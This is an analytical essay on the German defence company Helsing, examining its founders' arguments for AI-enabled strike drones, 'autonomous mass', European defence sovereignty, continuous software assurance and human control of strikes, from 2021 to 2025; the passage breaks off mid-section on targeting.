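# Helsing's argument for AI-enabled deterrence and European sovereignty

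## The company and its first argument, 2021 to early 2022

Helsing is a German defence company based in Munich. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021 to develop artificial intelligence for the armed forces of democratic countries. It started as a software firm and later began making drones too. In interviews, opinion articles and white papers, its founders argue that Europe can deter Russia with large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, and that Europeans should build and control those weapons themselves. In 2021 they made the more modest argument that software could get more out of the equipment that democracies already had.

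The three founders came from different fields. Reil left a doctorate in biology at Oxford in 2001 to start NaturalMotion, whose software produced the movements of characters in films and video games. In 2014 he sold it to the games company Zynga for $527 million, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. *Gundbert Scherf* (2025), a biographical note from the Estonian security institute ICDS, records that Scherf worked in the German defence ministry from 2014 to 2016 and oversaw aerospace and defence as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. Köhler, a theoretical physicist, had worked on medical AI at a research centre in Munich. He found that the methods for detecting drones were "not so dissimilar from how you would find cancer in large CT scans".

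Helsing was little known outside the defence world until 9 November 2021, when Daniel Ek, co-founder and then chief executive of Spotify, announced that his investment company Prima Materia would put €100 million into it. This was nearly all of a €102.5 million round. Earlier that year Helsing had raised €8.5 million from a group that included two founders of the online retailer Zalando, and the new money valued it at more than €400 million, according to Munich Startup's *Helsing*. Ek also joined the board, which Helsing's own lawyers, YPOG (2021), called the "advisory board". The company then had about 70 staff and very little revenue. Its 2022 revenue was about €1.2 million, according to the research firm Sacra's *Helsing*, which takes the figure from the company's German accounts. Helsing nonetheless mentioned "a number of large contracts" on its early website. Both can be true, since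 revenue often arrives years after a contract is signed, but Helsing had delivered little work when it first made its argument.

### The case for better software

The founders' argument started from a threat to democracies. In statements the press carried in November 2021, Reil contrasted democracies with "authoritarian regimes" but named no adversary. He later said more specifically that the starting point was Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general". Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* reports that Scherf likewise told journalists in Munich in 2025 that a growing threat to European democracies had led to the company's founding. These recollections, and the founders' later claim to have seen the threat in 2020, may well be accurate. But the texts of 2021 are vaguer, and people's memories of their own foresight are less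 reliable once a war has broken out.

The claim that Europe had neglected its defence has firmer support. According to Contrary Research, only four EU member states met NATO's spending benchmark of 2% of national income in 2021, compared with sixteen in 2024. But low spending does not by itself show that software was what Europe lacked, which was the more distinctive part of the founders' case.

Scherf made Helsing's first argument in the funding announcement. He said armed forces had more and more data and better connections, but could not process the data fast enough to make sense of it. In the text that Silicon Canals published, he called this "fundamentally a technology problem". An early version of Helsing's website put it more bluntly: "Defence has become a software problem." Helsing proposed software that would run on the vehicle itself, instead of in a distant data centre, and pick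 out the patterns that matter in raw signals from cameras, radar and other sensors. The software would then combine the results from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, so that a commander could decide sooner and with fewer mistakes.

Helsing wrote that it would "transform the capabilities of existing hardware assets", which did not require a new tank or aircraft. It later gave the example of the German Eurofighter, where its software was to improve electronic warfare, the jet's ability to detect and disrupt enemy radar and radio signals. When Helsing agreed a partnership with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall in 2022, the two companies again planned to refit existing platforms. Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year* quotes Scherf describing Helsing at the time as "focused purely on software and AI", though the company soon expanded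 beyond that.

Ordinarily a defence ministry writes a requirement, invites bids and pays a contractor to develop the product. Scherf also objected to this approach, saying that such "linear processes" cannot keep up with the "exponential speed of technology", in a statement carried by Today USA Tech News' *Daniel Ek’s fund puts €100M into defence startup Helsing.ai, to support democracies* (2021). Helsing would instead fund development itself and then offer a working product. This argument is slightly at odds with the claim that the problem is fundamentally technological. If slow procurement holds armies back, a better product can be delayed just as long as a worse one. Self-funding shortens the development stage, but a ministry must still test the result, certify it and find the money. It also lets the company choose, at least at first, which military problems to solve.

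How far the software would go towards choosing targets was less clear. Munich Startup reported that the AI was not meant to identify military targets itself, only to help officers analyse the situation. According to Billboard's *Daniel Ek, Defense Tech and Why Some Artists Have Joined a Call*, Helsing's executives told the Financial Times that they used sensor data to help soldiers detect enemy drones and hostile troops. The two descriptions differ little, because detection is the first step in what armies call the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An officer who acts on a machine's detection has already relied on it for part of the decision. Keeping a "human in the loop", so that a person approves each strike, is a familiar safeguard, but Helsing acknowledged that a person's ability to scrutinise an AI system depends on fatigue, mental workload, the design of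 the display and how reliable the system seems.

### From better software to deterrence

Better information helps an army fight, but whether it also prevents a war depends on what a possible attacker believes. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that an attack would fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, for example with nuclear weapons. Punishment can deter even an attacker who expects to take the territory, but the attacker may doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a border district that has already fallen. Denial depends less on the defender's resolve and more on its forces, which must be good enough and close enough to stop the attack.

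Helsing's reasoning is a form of deterrence by denial, although the early texts do not use the word "denial". They refer to keeping liberal democracies "from harm" and to technology to "deter and defend". In the Rheinmetall announcement of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Scherf said that recent events had shown that democracies "need to be able to protect and deter". He did not explain how a software upgrade would affect an adversary's decisions, which left a gap in the first version of the argument. An adversary can use satellite images to count tanks near a border, but not to tell whether the tanks have better image recognition than last year. Unless the adversary learns of the improvement through exercises, publicity or the experience of another war, the upgrade may help to win a battle but fail to deter the attack.

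### What "sovereignty" covers

From the start the founders joined this military case to a political one. Sovereignty in defence is the ability to decide on, make, update and use weapons without another state's or a foreign firm's consent. The word covers four separate matters:

- Ownership of the firm, which determines whose investors and directors can redirect it, sell it or close it.
- The place of manufacture, which counts when a war or an embargo cuts off parts.
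- Control of data and updates. A supplier that hosts a customer's mission data, or must approve each new software version, can weaken a weapon simply by doing nothing.
- The decision on use. A country may own a weapon outright and still need an ally's permission to fire it at certain targets.

A country can have any one of these without the others. A missile assembled in Bavaria may run on software that only a foreign vendor can change, and a European company may depend on imported chips.

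In 2021 Helsing's offer was mostly about data and updates. It promised each country "sovereign, national-eyes-only technology access" and set up businesses in Germany and Britain, with a French one to follow, so that each government would deal with a company in its own country. Its mission statement addressed who decides how the technology is used, saying that democratic societies should be "free to make sovereign decisions and control their ethical standards". Plural's *Helsing*, a page by one of the company's first investors, repeats that statement. Helsing said little about manufacturing because it had no hardware to make. It had British, French and German shareholders and the backing of Ek's European fund, and American investors joined later.

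These early promises were more national than European. A Munich company is still foreign to a ministry in Paris, and a French subsidiary only partly changes that, since the owners and most of the engineers may be elsewhere. Helsing also stood to gain from the appeal to sovereignty, though that does not make the argument wrong. European buyers ask who can see their mission data and whether a critical capability depends on an American vendor, and Sacra's *Helsing's Edge in European Defense* counts Helsing's answers as a commercial advantage.

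### Why engineers should build weapons, and for whom

Helsing needed programmers, and in 2021 many programmers did not want to work on weapons. Reil often brought up the 2018 protest in which Google employees objected to their company's contract with the Pentagon. He could not understand their objection. He argued that open societies need protection, and asked, "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?" Helsing called such work a civic duty and argued that societies that care about ethics "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". The people who build a system make many small choices about what it can do and how a person supervises it, and those who refuse to take part leave these choices to others.

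Mattwich and Wong, two engineers who joined in 2022, gave nearly the same reason. In *How we got into defence tech and why we're joining Helsing*, they wrote that militaries everywhere were adopting AI and that democracies had to lead to secure its most responsible use. They wrote this on their new employer's blog and had already won a European Defence Agency prize for earlier military work, so they are poor examples of the sceptics Reil wanted to persuade.

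The problem with this reasoning is that nearly anyone can use it. An engineer in an authoritarian state may also believe that the country needs protection and that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Helsing's version differs because the company restricts who it sells to, so its argument depends heavily on how firm that restriction is.

In its November 2021 announcement, the company said it would "focus on serving countries which meet the highest democratic standards". "Focus on" is looser than "only", though Munich Startup already understood the commitment as exclusive, and Contrary Research later described it the same way. According to Contrary Research, the founders began with the Democracy Index, an annual rating associated with *The Economist*, but found it inadequate because it did not settle borderline cases or capture how a state behaves in war. The 2021 index, for example, classed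 France, one of Helsing's three home markets, as a "flawed democracy" and Ukraine, later its best-known customer, as a "hybrid regime". The company moved to its own quantitative and qualitative guidelines, which staff discuss in ethics workshops. Judgement of this kind is probably unavoidable, and it allowed Helsing to help a country under attack that a strict reading of the index would have excluded. It also means that the three founders, who have a financial interest in the sale, make the final decision on whether a country qualifies. Governments also have a say through export controls, but they apply their own criteria.

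A harder case is a customer that elects leaders who then dismantle its courts and free press. Helsing's ethics text covers choosing customers and recording the reasons, but it sets out no procedure for leaving one. The company could stop supplying updates, which would make its software less useful over time, because software trained to recognise an enemy's radars and vehicles loses value as the enemy changes them. But the promise of sovereign access should rule out a supplier having that power over its customer. If the customer can instead maintain and update everything alone, Helsing can no longer enforce its democratic test after delivery. Helsing can keep some control over what its customers do later or give them full control, but its early statements promise the benefits of both.

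### The protest at Ek's investment

The first public objections came from musicians. Within days of Ek's announcement, Spotify users were closing their accounts under the slogan "Boycott Spotify". The British producer Darren Sangita removed his music, the German producer Skee Mask urged followers to stop paying for the service, and the Brooklyn percussionist Sameer Gupta withdrew his albums. The magazine Resident Advisor found that 80% of those who replied to Ek on Twitter were unhappy with the investment, and Mixmag Asia's *Artists criticise Spotify CEO's €100 million investment in AI defence tech* repeated the figure. People who reply to such a post are seldom a representative sample. The early protesters were also mostly little-known; Billboard reported that Sangita had 2,141 followers on one platform.

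Gupta objected on financial grounds, because Spotify paid musicians poorly and its founder was now putting his fortune into military technology. Sangita also objected to the technology itself. He said AI would process information faster, so that armies could "accurately deliver a higher kill ratio", in comments reprinted by Spitfire Hip Hop. This description is close to Helsing's own promise of faster and more accurate decisions. Sangita and Helsing's founders disagreed about whether a democracy's army should become better at killing, which no software safeguard can settle. Anita Ramasastry, a law professor at the University of Washington, would not discuss the companies involved but told Billboard that a firm should have a human rights policy to guide its investments.

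Spotify and Prima Materia declined to comment to Billboard. The closest thing to an answer was in the earlier funding announcement, where Reil said that control and accountability had to be "designed into the technology from the outset" and Ek called for ethical, transparent and responsible AI. These statements address the fear of misuse more than the objections of people who, like Sangita, oppose the intended use.

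The protest returned on a larger scale in 2025, after Prima Materia led another funding round. The American band Deerhoof left Spotify, saying "We don't want our music killing people" (Michigan Public, 2025), and the British group Massive Attack also withdrew. Some campaigners now claimed that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, found no evidence for this and traced the confusion partly to artists who had announced two separate boycotts in one statement. Helsing replied that Ukraine was the only war zone where its technology was in use, and that other European customers held it as a deterrent. The reply answered the claim about Gaza, but it described only where Helsing's products were in September 2025. It was narrower than the rule about democracies and did not commit Helsing to refuse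 to sell to a democracy outside Europe.

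## How the war in Ukraine turned a software argument into an argument for mass, 2022 to 2024

Helsing was not yet a year old when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the end of 2024 it was making its own strike drone, which flies to a target and explodes. Its founders had first argued that better software would get more out of the tanks and jets Europe already had, but they now argued that software would make large numbers of cheap weapons good enough to hold off a bigger army.

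### From satellite images to a drone

Most of what Helsing has said about this change comes from a press day in Munich in July 2025. According to Ukrinform, Ukraine first asked the company for help with satellite radar images, which were arriving in larger volumes than people could process, and Helsing automated part of the work. It then looked at how its software could make artillery more accurate, but its Ukrainian partners said they first needed strike drones that could fly 40 to 100 kilometres, beyond the reach of ordinary artillery, and keep working under heavy jamming.

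The first result was the HF-1, a plywood drone built with the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. Helsing developed the electronics and the AI, and Terminal Autonomy produced the airframe, according to the defence publisher Janes. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024) reported that Germany had agreed to pay for 4,000 of them in a military aid package announced in June 2024. On 2 December 2024 Helsing unveiled the HX-2, which uses the same software on an airframe of the company's own design. Helsing did not yet have a contract for the new drone, which weighs 12 kilograms, carries up to four kilograms of explosives and has a stated range of 100 kilometres.

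Statements from the time broadly support this account, but they show that Helsing was slow to change its public argument. Seven months into the war, Rheinmetall (2022) and Helsing named digitisation and "AI-supported mission systems" as a key lesson from Ukraine. In September 2023 Helsing (2023) still advertised a "software-only approach", though it already had staff in Ukraine. Bloomberg dates the start of its work on drone production to late 2023. Even in February 2024, when Helsing agreed to help put AI into Ukrainian-made drones, Scherf spoke only of software. In the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine's *AI in Ukrainian-made drones*, the minister Alexander Kamyshin did link the agreement to numbers, saying that a country facing a larger enemy had to prevail through technology.

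The order of events is less certain. In July 2025 Helsing dated its artillery work to about eighteen months earlier, around the start of 2024, and said the request for drones came afterward. If work on drones had already begun in late 2023, either the two projects overlapped or the dates are imprecise. Later accounts also described the request more specifically. In a February 2025 statement carried by Odessa Journal's *Helsing expands cooperation with the Ukrainian defense industry*, Helsing said it had signed the 2024 agreement in response to a call for strike drones that could resist electronic warfare. The ministry's notice of the agreement mentions neither strike drones nor jamming. Ukraine may well have asked for such drones, since jamming was a severe problem at the front, but the evidence for the request comes from Helsing, which went on to sell them.

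Scherf said Helsing made hardware because armies wanted its software sooner than the company could fit it into older systems. Integration was possible, he said in Munich, but not "at the speed we considered necessary". The Eurofighter upgrade supports his account. In June 2023, the German government chose Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab to upgrade the jet's electronic warfare, and two years later Helsing was still integrating its software.

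This explains why Helsing turned away from old platforms, but not why it needed its own drone, since the HF-1 already carried its software on another firm's new airframe. Köhler gave a better reason when he said that the war had shown how much the speed and scale of production mattered, and that drones were the easiest weapon to scale. A company that designs the whole drone can make it easier to manufacture and choose the suppliers. It can also charge for the whole drone, which gave Helsing a commercial reason to build one.

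### The premises of autonomous mass

Scherf calls the combination of simple hardware and capable software "autonomous mass". Pieced together from the founders' statements between 2024 and 2025, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Russia can bring more soldiers and equipment to NATO's eastern border than Europe can.
2. Europe cannot produce complex weapons, such as tanks and guided missiles, fast enough to catch up.
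3. It can produce simple drones quickly and cheaply.
4. Software makes simple drones precise, and engineers can update it when the enemy adapts.
5. Large numbers of such drones can therefore offset Russia's advantage, and Russia is less likely to attack if it knows this.

The argument for mass fixes a weakness in the 2021 software argument, because an adversary can notice thousands of new drones far more easily than a software upgrade. At the launch of the HX-2, Helsing (2024) quoted Köhler as saying that the drones, deployed along borders at scale, could serve as a "counter invasion shield". This was deterrence by denial, though not by that name, and in 2025 the idea developed into the company's campaign for a drone wall.

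Scherf and Reil say a cheap drone can be good enough as a result of "inverting the capability triangle", a phrase that Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) quoted from the same press day. In traditional defence, they say, most of the effort goes into a complex platform such as a tank or jet, and software supports it. They want to reverse this, so that sensors and autonomy provide most of the capability and the platform only has to carry them. The expensive part is then the software, which a company can copy onto the next drone at almost no cost. Köhler said the same program ran Helsing's AI models on the Eurofighter and on a small drone.

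The triangle usefully shows where Helsing wants the money to go, but it understates how much still depends on the platform. Software cannot increase the HX-2's four-kilogram payload. Helsing's progress from the HF-1 to the HX-2 came partly from a better airframe. According to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, the HX-2's X-shaped wings allow sharper manoeuvres than the HF-1's wing could.

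The other half of the case is price. In early 2025 an HX-2 was expected to cost around $30,000, about a sixth of the price of a Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, and it has about twenty times the range. The cost of each destroyed target, which is the price divided by the chance of success, matters more to a buyer than the price alone. By that measure, the HX-2 is still cheaper if it succeeds more than a sixth as often as a Javelin. That is a wide margin, but the two weapons also do different jobs. A soldier fires a Javelin at a tank a few kilometres away, and it hits within seconds. An HX-2 cruises at 80 to 90 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour to reach a target at its full range, and the target may have moved by then.

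### What the war supports

The founders overstate the first premise when they describe Russia as outnumbering NATO in soldiers and machines, since the alliance as a whole has more soldiers. Reil's evidence was that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most of them into storage. He concluded that "we have to assume" Russia intends to use them, probably not in Ukraine. Stored tanks show what Russia could do later, but they are weak evidence that it plans to do so. The premise is more persuasive as an argument about time. Allied tanks might take days or weeks to reach the border, whereas soldiers already there could launch a large drone attack almost at once.

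The war better supports the claims about production. Scherf pointed out that European manufacturers had been working two or three shifts for three years and still struggled to expand, because complex components are hard to make in quantity. Ukraine, meanwhile, raised its drone output very quickly. In Ukrinform's *Helsing defence company*, Scherf praised this and said Ukrainian firms had focused on FPVs, small drones that a pilot steers through a video link.

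Whether Helsing can do the same is a separate question. Its staff told journalists that the drone's core frame takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting the motors and electronics. The company has also promised to avoid Chinese components, which narrows its choice of suppliers. In December 2024 it aimed to make tens of thousands of HX-2s a year. In July 2025 it said its factory in southern Germany could make 450 a month, or 5,400 a year, and a second factory could bring the total to about 2,500 a month. Increasing production takes time even for simple weapons, and a company will not hire the workers without orders.

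The evidence from Ukraine is weakest for Helsing's most distinctive claim, that AI is needed. Bloomberg reported that by late 2024 cheap drones carrying bombs were everywhere in Ukraine and had changed the economics of the war. Most had simple electronics and a human pilot. Their success shows that mass works, and that it can work with very little autonomy. A European government could reasonably conclude that it should buy basic drones and train pilots in large numbers.

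Helsing's answer is that basic drones fail where its own are meant to work. Ukraine's cheap drones mostly fly a few tens of kilometres at best, and jamming can cut the link to the pilot or block satellite navigation. The HX-2 navigates by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with a stored map, and it can follow a target without a link once it has locked on. Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's drone work in Ukraine, said that battlefield conditions change about every two weeks, which is a good reason to prefer weapons that engineers can update. So the case for AI is fairly strong for strikes 40 to 100 kilometres away and much weaker close to the front line.

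Helsing's argument would be stronger with results. By July 2025 Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s and said Ukraine had used "several hundred" of them. It showed journalists videos of successful strikes, but videos chosen by the company do not show how many drones missed. Helsing also called the HX-2 immune to electronic warfare on its website. When Ukrinform asked Brünjes about this, he was more modest and described what the drone does when it loses contact.

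Drones may not offset a larger army, even if every one of them works. Scherf says that new technology can have 10 or 100 times more impact than the resources put into it. His favourite example is Ukraine, which he says crippled half of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without having a navy. But attacking a few ships at sea is not much like stopping an army that crosses a land border on a broad front. On land, Ukraine's drones have inflicted heavy losses on Russia without ending the invasion. An enemy that advances slowly and with heavy losses could still take too much of a country as small as Estonia.

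Russia can build drones too. Helsing modelled its ambitions for the HX-2 on the Lancet, a Russian strike drone that Scherf called the first to go into mass production. Calibre Defence cites a pro-Russian group's count of more than 3,400 Lancet uses, with a peak of 300 in May 2024, when Russia was attacking the Kharkiv region and struck Ukrainian vehicles and howitzers to stop them from reinforcing its defence. Massed autonomous weapons offset Russian numbers only if Europe has more of them than Russia, or better software, and keeps that lead.

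Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, doubts that drone swarms will reduce the number of soldiers needed. He told Bloomberg that swarms still need many people to operate them, are hard to coordinate and would be an "auxiliary tool" for Ukraine. Helsing replies that its Altra software lets one operator control dozens of drones. That would reduce the number of pilots, but other soldiers would still have to transport, arm and launch the drones. Helsing declined Bloomberg's request for a demonstration in 2024.

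### How to approve a weapon that keeps changing

If cheap drones need frequent updates to be effective, an army has to be able to approve those updates just as often. Helsing addressed this problem in *Software-defined assurance* (2024), two weeks after unveiling the HX-2. Assurance is the testing and certification that show a military system is safe and effective enough to use. Defence ministries usually do this once, for hardware and software together, and may not repeat it until a major upgrade ten years later. If a drone's software changes every few weeks, that approval would soon apply only to an outdated version.

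Helsing proposes to make testing continuous. A ministry would first approve the software for a limited set of conditions, then extend the approval as new conditions became relevant. A drone might start with daylight flights over farmland and gain approval for snow or forest later. The software would record how it performed in use, including in conditions nobody had tested, and engineers would use these records in the next round.

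The second proposal is to test software separately from hardware, so that one program can run on many machines. Engineers would define a fixed interface between the two, test the software automatically on real and simulated data, and then check that it works on each new drone or vehicle. Helsing also wants to test how systems behave together, since nobody can list every possible interaction in advance. Ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. AI also needs its own test methods, because traditional tests can measure how much of a program's code they have run, but this reveals little about a model that learned its behaviour from data.

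Governments would have to pay for the test infrastructure, write new standards, change how they buy weapons and require open interfaces between different companies' products. Helsing suggests starting with one or two large programmes. It also wants ministries to weigh speed against reliability openly, instead of insisting on full certification in peacetime and dropping it in wartime.

These changes would suit Helsing well. It sells one software system for many platforms, so it would gain each time it could reuse an approval, and open interfaces would let it onto platforms that its older competitors control. But Helsing also proposes, against its own interests, that customers own the test data, the simulations and the definitions of operating conditions, so that other companies can use them too. A ministry could then compare Helsing's software with a rival's on equal terms. The ministry would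 still depend on Helsing for changes to the software, so it would gain only part of the control that the company's promise of sovereignty implies.

The proposal is mostly sensible, because armies that approve software once a decade will struggle against an enemy that adapts every two weeks. Running one program on thousands of drones is efficient, but it also creates the main risk, which is that a fault the tests miss will affect all of them at once. Simulations can run millions of times, but they are only as reliable as their data, and data from the fields of eastern Ukraine may not prepare a drone for a forest in Latvia.

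### Who decides on a strike

Helsing was already stressing the human in the loop in 2023, and at the launch of the HX-2 Scherf promised "full human control and oversight". But the company also advertised the drone as immune to jamming. The two promises are in tension because jamming cuts the link between the drone and its operator. Janes took the claim of immunity to mean that an HX-2 could search for, identify and attack targets after losing that link.

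Brünjes gave a more careful description in July 2025. If the drone loses contact before a person has approved the strike, it returns to the last point where it had a connection, and the operator decides again. If it loses contact after approval, it can finish the attack alone. He confirmed that the drone could technically strike without approval, but said that Helsing was not offering this to Ukrainian forces "at this time". He had seen targets close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and wanted a person to make such decisions. He added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be different, because a country should not lose over ethical limits that its enemy ignores.

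Reil has also spoken of a human on the loop when drones are used in large numbers, meaning that a person supervises and can intervene but does not have to approve the drones' actions first. Scherf was far more categorical in an interview with *Der Spiegel*. "No machine in our system makes any decision," he said, according to the English summary in osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*.

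Scherf's statement is hard to accept literally. The HX-2 can detect and classify objects on its own, and these are decisions in the ordinary sense, since an operator may never see what the software missed. Scherf presumably meant that no machine makes the final decision to attack. If so, he and Brünjes agree about how Ukraine used the drones in 2025, but much less about the future. Europe would buy these drones to deter a full-scale war with Russia. Brünjes left the question open for such a war, which is also where Reil's mass use would occur. Helsing's assurances therefore describe its present practice and do not commit it to anything in a full-scale war.

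Using many drones at once makes human approval even harder. If one operator controls 24 drones and needs 30 seconds to examine each target, and all the drones find targets at the same time, the last approval comes after twelve minutes. In that time, a column of vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres. The operator can go faster by looking less carefully, or by approving the whole column at once without examining each target. More operators would solve the problem, but the swarm would then save less manpower. Scherf has argued that Altra gives operators more time by combining what several drones see. This probably helps when targets appear one by one, but it helps least against a mass invasion.

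Defenders of the technology have a reasonable point when they compare it with artillery. Scherf said that traditional artillery is comparatively "blind", and a drone with a camera may well kill fewer bystanders than a barrage of shells. But this does not show that a drone is as safe without human approval as with it. Some critics reject the weapon altogether. Before the Bundestag's committees voted on the first purchases, IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, complained that the public was debating whether the drones worked and hardly anyone was asking whether Germany should have them.

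Frank Sauer takes a position between these in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*. He regards autonomy in weapons as neither new nor wrong in itself, but argues that Germany needs national rules for it and that such rules would bring no military disadvantage. If he is right, Brünjes's fear of losing a war over ethics is a poor reason to go without them. Rules written in peacetime would also let the government, rather than the company, decide when an operator may approve a group of targets and what a drone must do when it loses contact.

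## The drone wall and the campaign for European procurement, 2025

In March 2025 Scherf told the German news agency dpa that Helsing's proposed shield of drones along Europe's borders, a "drone wall", "could be set up within a year". According to *"Drone wall" possible within a year* (Dörges, 2025), he wanted to concentrate tens of thousands of strike drones on NATO's eastern flank, a border about 3,000 kilometres long. Satellites, other reconnaissance systems and probably reconnaissance drones would find the targets. The wall would attack enemy units but let allied troops through, so it could also replace minefields.

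Unlike mines, drones can go to wherever the enemy attacks, and an operator can call them off. But a mine needs no operator, battery or information about the enemy. A drone wall is a large stock of ammunition that protects a border only while the soldiers, vehicles and data links it depends on still function.

An army with tens of thousands of drones could also use only a fraction of them against a single breakthrough at first. If it spread 30,000 evenly along the border, it would have ten per kilometre. With a range of 100 kilometres, only the roughly 2,000 drones within that distance on either side of the breakthrough could reach it. Planners would put more drones where they expected an attack, and lorries could bring others over the following days.

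Scherf argued that drones fight tanks at less than 1% of the cost. An HX-2 costs about $30,000, so this is true of a tank worth more than $3 million if one drone is enough. If it takes ten, the figure rises to 10%, which is still a good exchange. *"Drone wall" on NATO eastern flank possible in a year* (Hoffmann, 2025), dpa's English version of the interview, reports that Scherf saw drones as a supplement to tanks and artillery. He complained that Europeans still counted Russia's tanks, aircraft and ships, as in the Cold War, and then spent heavily to get close to parity.

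### Three plans under one name

Lithuania used the term before Scherf did, announcing a "drone wall" in 2024 to monitor the border and stop hostile drones. Franz Enders of IMI, the antimilitarist research group, writes that the Baltic states continued the project alone. He cites German Foreign Policy, a news site with a similar outlook, which speculated that the project lacked wider support because there were bigger plans.

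By autumn 2025 the European Commission had its own plan for a "European Drone Wall". *Eastern Flank Watch and European Drone Wall* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that Russian drones had entered Polish and Romanian airspace and that at least ten European countries had reported drones over airports and military sites. In October the Commission renamed the plan the European Drone Defence Initiative. It is mainly meant to detect, track and neutralise hostile drones, and the Commission wants it fully working by the end of 2027. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states considered it urgent, while France, Germany, Italy and Greece questioned its cost and feasibility, and whether the EU was intruding on national defence.

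The Commission's plan overlaps somewhat with Helsing's because it also includes drones for precision strikes. But the HX-2 attacks ground targets and could not have shot down the drones over Poland. In Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025), Reil said that the incursions had started to "sharpen people's minds" and that governments now wanted to buy faster. He may well be right about the mood, but people who want protection from Russian drones have not endorsed a stockpile of strike drones, and the plans' shared name makes it easy to confuse the two.

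### How many drones would an army need?

At its press day in July 2025, Helsing's team said the German army alone would need nearly 200,000 autonomous systems for a full-scale war with Russia, a much larger number than Scherf had given in March. The team estimated that the army would use up to 2,000 a day and would need enough for the first 60 days, while factories increased production, which makes 120,000. The team also expected Russia to know where many of the depots were and to destroy 40 to 50% of the stock in the first hours. To have 120,000 left, the army would have to start with 200,000 if it lost 40%, or 240,000 if it lost half, so Helsing's figure assumes the lower loss.

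Helsing could not have filled such a stockpile soon with the factory capacity it had in 2025. Making 200,000 HX-2s would take 37 years at its July capacity of 450 a month, almost 17 years at 1,000 a month, and nearly seven years at the 2,500 a month planned with a second factory. The company also planned more factories that could make tens of thousands a month in a conflict, but even that might not be enough for an army that used 2,000 a day, or 60,000 a month.

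These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Helsing, because the 2,000 a day covers all autonomous systems, not only the HX-2. Other manufacturers would supply many of them, and some would be simpler and quicker to make. A bigger problem is that Resilience Media reports that the team "have been briefed" on the figures but doesn't say who briefed them, so the figures may come from army planners or from someone in the industry. The calculation also assumes that "up to 2,000" means 2,000 on each of the 60 days, so the result is closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

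The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed losses. If the army hid and dispersed its depots well enough to lose only 10%, it would need about 133,000 systems instead of 200,000, saving about $2 billion at the price of an HX-2. Better storage might therefore cost less than more drones, though a drone manufacturer has little reason to recommend it. A large stockpile is also hard to reconcile with Helsing's claim that battlefield conditions change every two weeks. Engineers can update a stored drone's software, but its radio, camera and motors will age.

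### Would massed drones deter Russia?

Deterrence by denial works only if the drones can stop an attack and Russia believes that they can. Some evidence favours Helsing. In May 2025, about ten Ukrainians with drones played the enemy in Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to later press accounts, they made simulated strikes that knocked out 17 armoured vehicles in half a day, but the NATO troops had made little effort to hide. The exercise is good evidence that drones can devastate an army that has not adapted to them, but weaker evidence that they could do the same to Russia's army, which had by then spent three years adapting.

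Cost is another point in Helsing's favour. Clapp cites an expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies who considers it financially unsustainable for NATO to shoot down cheap drones with fighter jets and expensive missiles. Scherf pointed out that Russia would have the same problem with a mass of HX-2s. But Russia would have had years to look for cheaper defences. Table.Media's *Project A-Gründer soll neuer CEO von Stark werden* notes that drones at first gave Ukraine an advantage and time, but that Russia has since caught up considerably with know-how from Iran.

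If Russia can destroy half of the drones in a few hours, as Helsing estimates, it gains a lot by attacking without warning. The defenders would want to move or launch their drones at the first sign of trouble, when they know least about what is happening. The stock could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even though it would make a long war harder for Russia to win. The remedy is to disperse the drones in peacetime, which takes land, guards and trained soldiers in the border states.

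Scherf argued that autonomous systems are "made for democracies", because democracies value life and will not fight a war of attrition that costs many lives. But an army that uses 2,000 systems a day for two months is still fighting a war of attrition. It would lose fewer soldiers if the machines did the most dangerous work, but it would have to keep pace with Russia's drone production.

The analysts in Clapp's briefing disagreed about the EU's drone wall, and some of their points also apply to Helsing's. One called the EU plan largely symbolic, a way to reassure worried populations, and preferred to strengthen Ukraine's ability to strike deep inside Russia. Another found it promising if governments coordinated it properly and adjusted their laws. According to Dörges, German military planners regarded drones as a necessary addition to tanks and artillery. This modest view is easier to defend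 than the idea of a wall. Drones near the border could slow an invasion and make a quick seizure of territory less likely to succeed, but other forces would have to hold or retake the ground. That is compatible with Gady's doubt, raised in 2024, that swarms would save soldiers.

### Who finds the targets, and who gets the money

A drone that can fly 100 kilometres is of little use unless its operators know where to send it. At the press day Scherf called targeting "the absolute core domain in modern defence". He wanted Europe to find targets from space in almost real time and connect this information to the kill chain on land. Europe has good reason to worry about depending on the United States for targeting, because Washington suddenly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025 (CNAS, *There's a Way Forward for Sovereign European Space Intel*, 2026).

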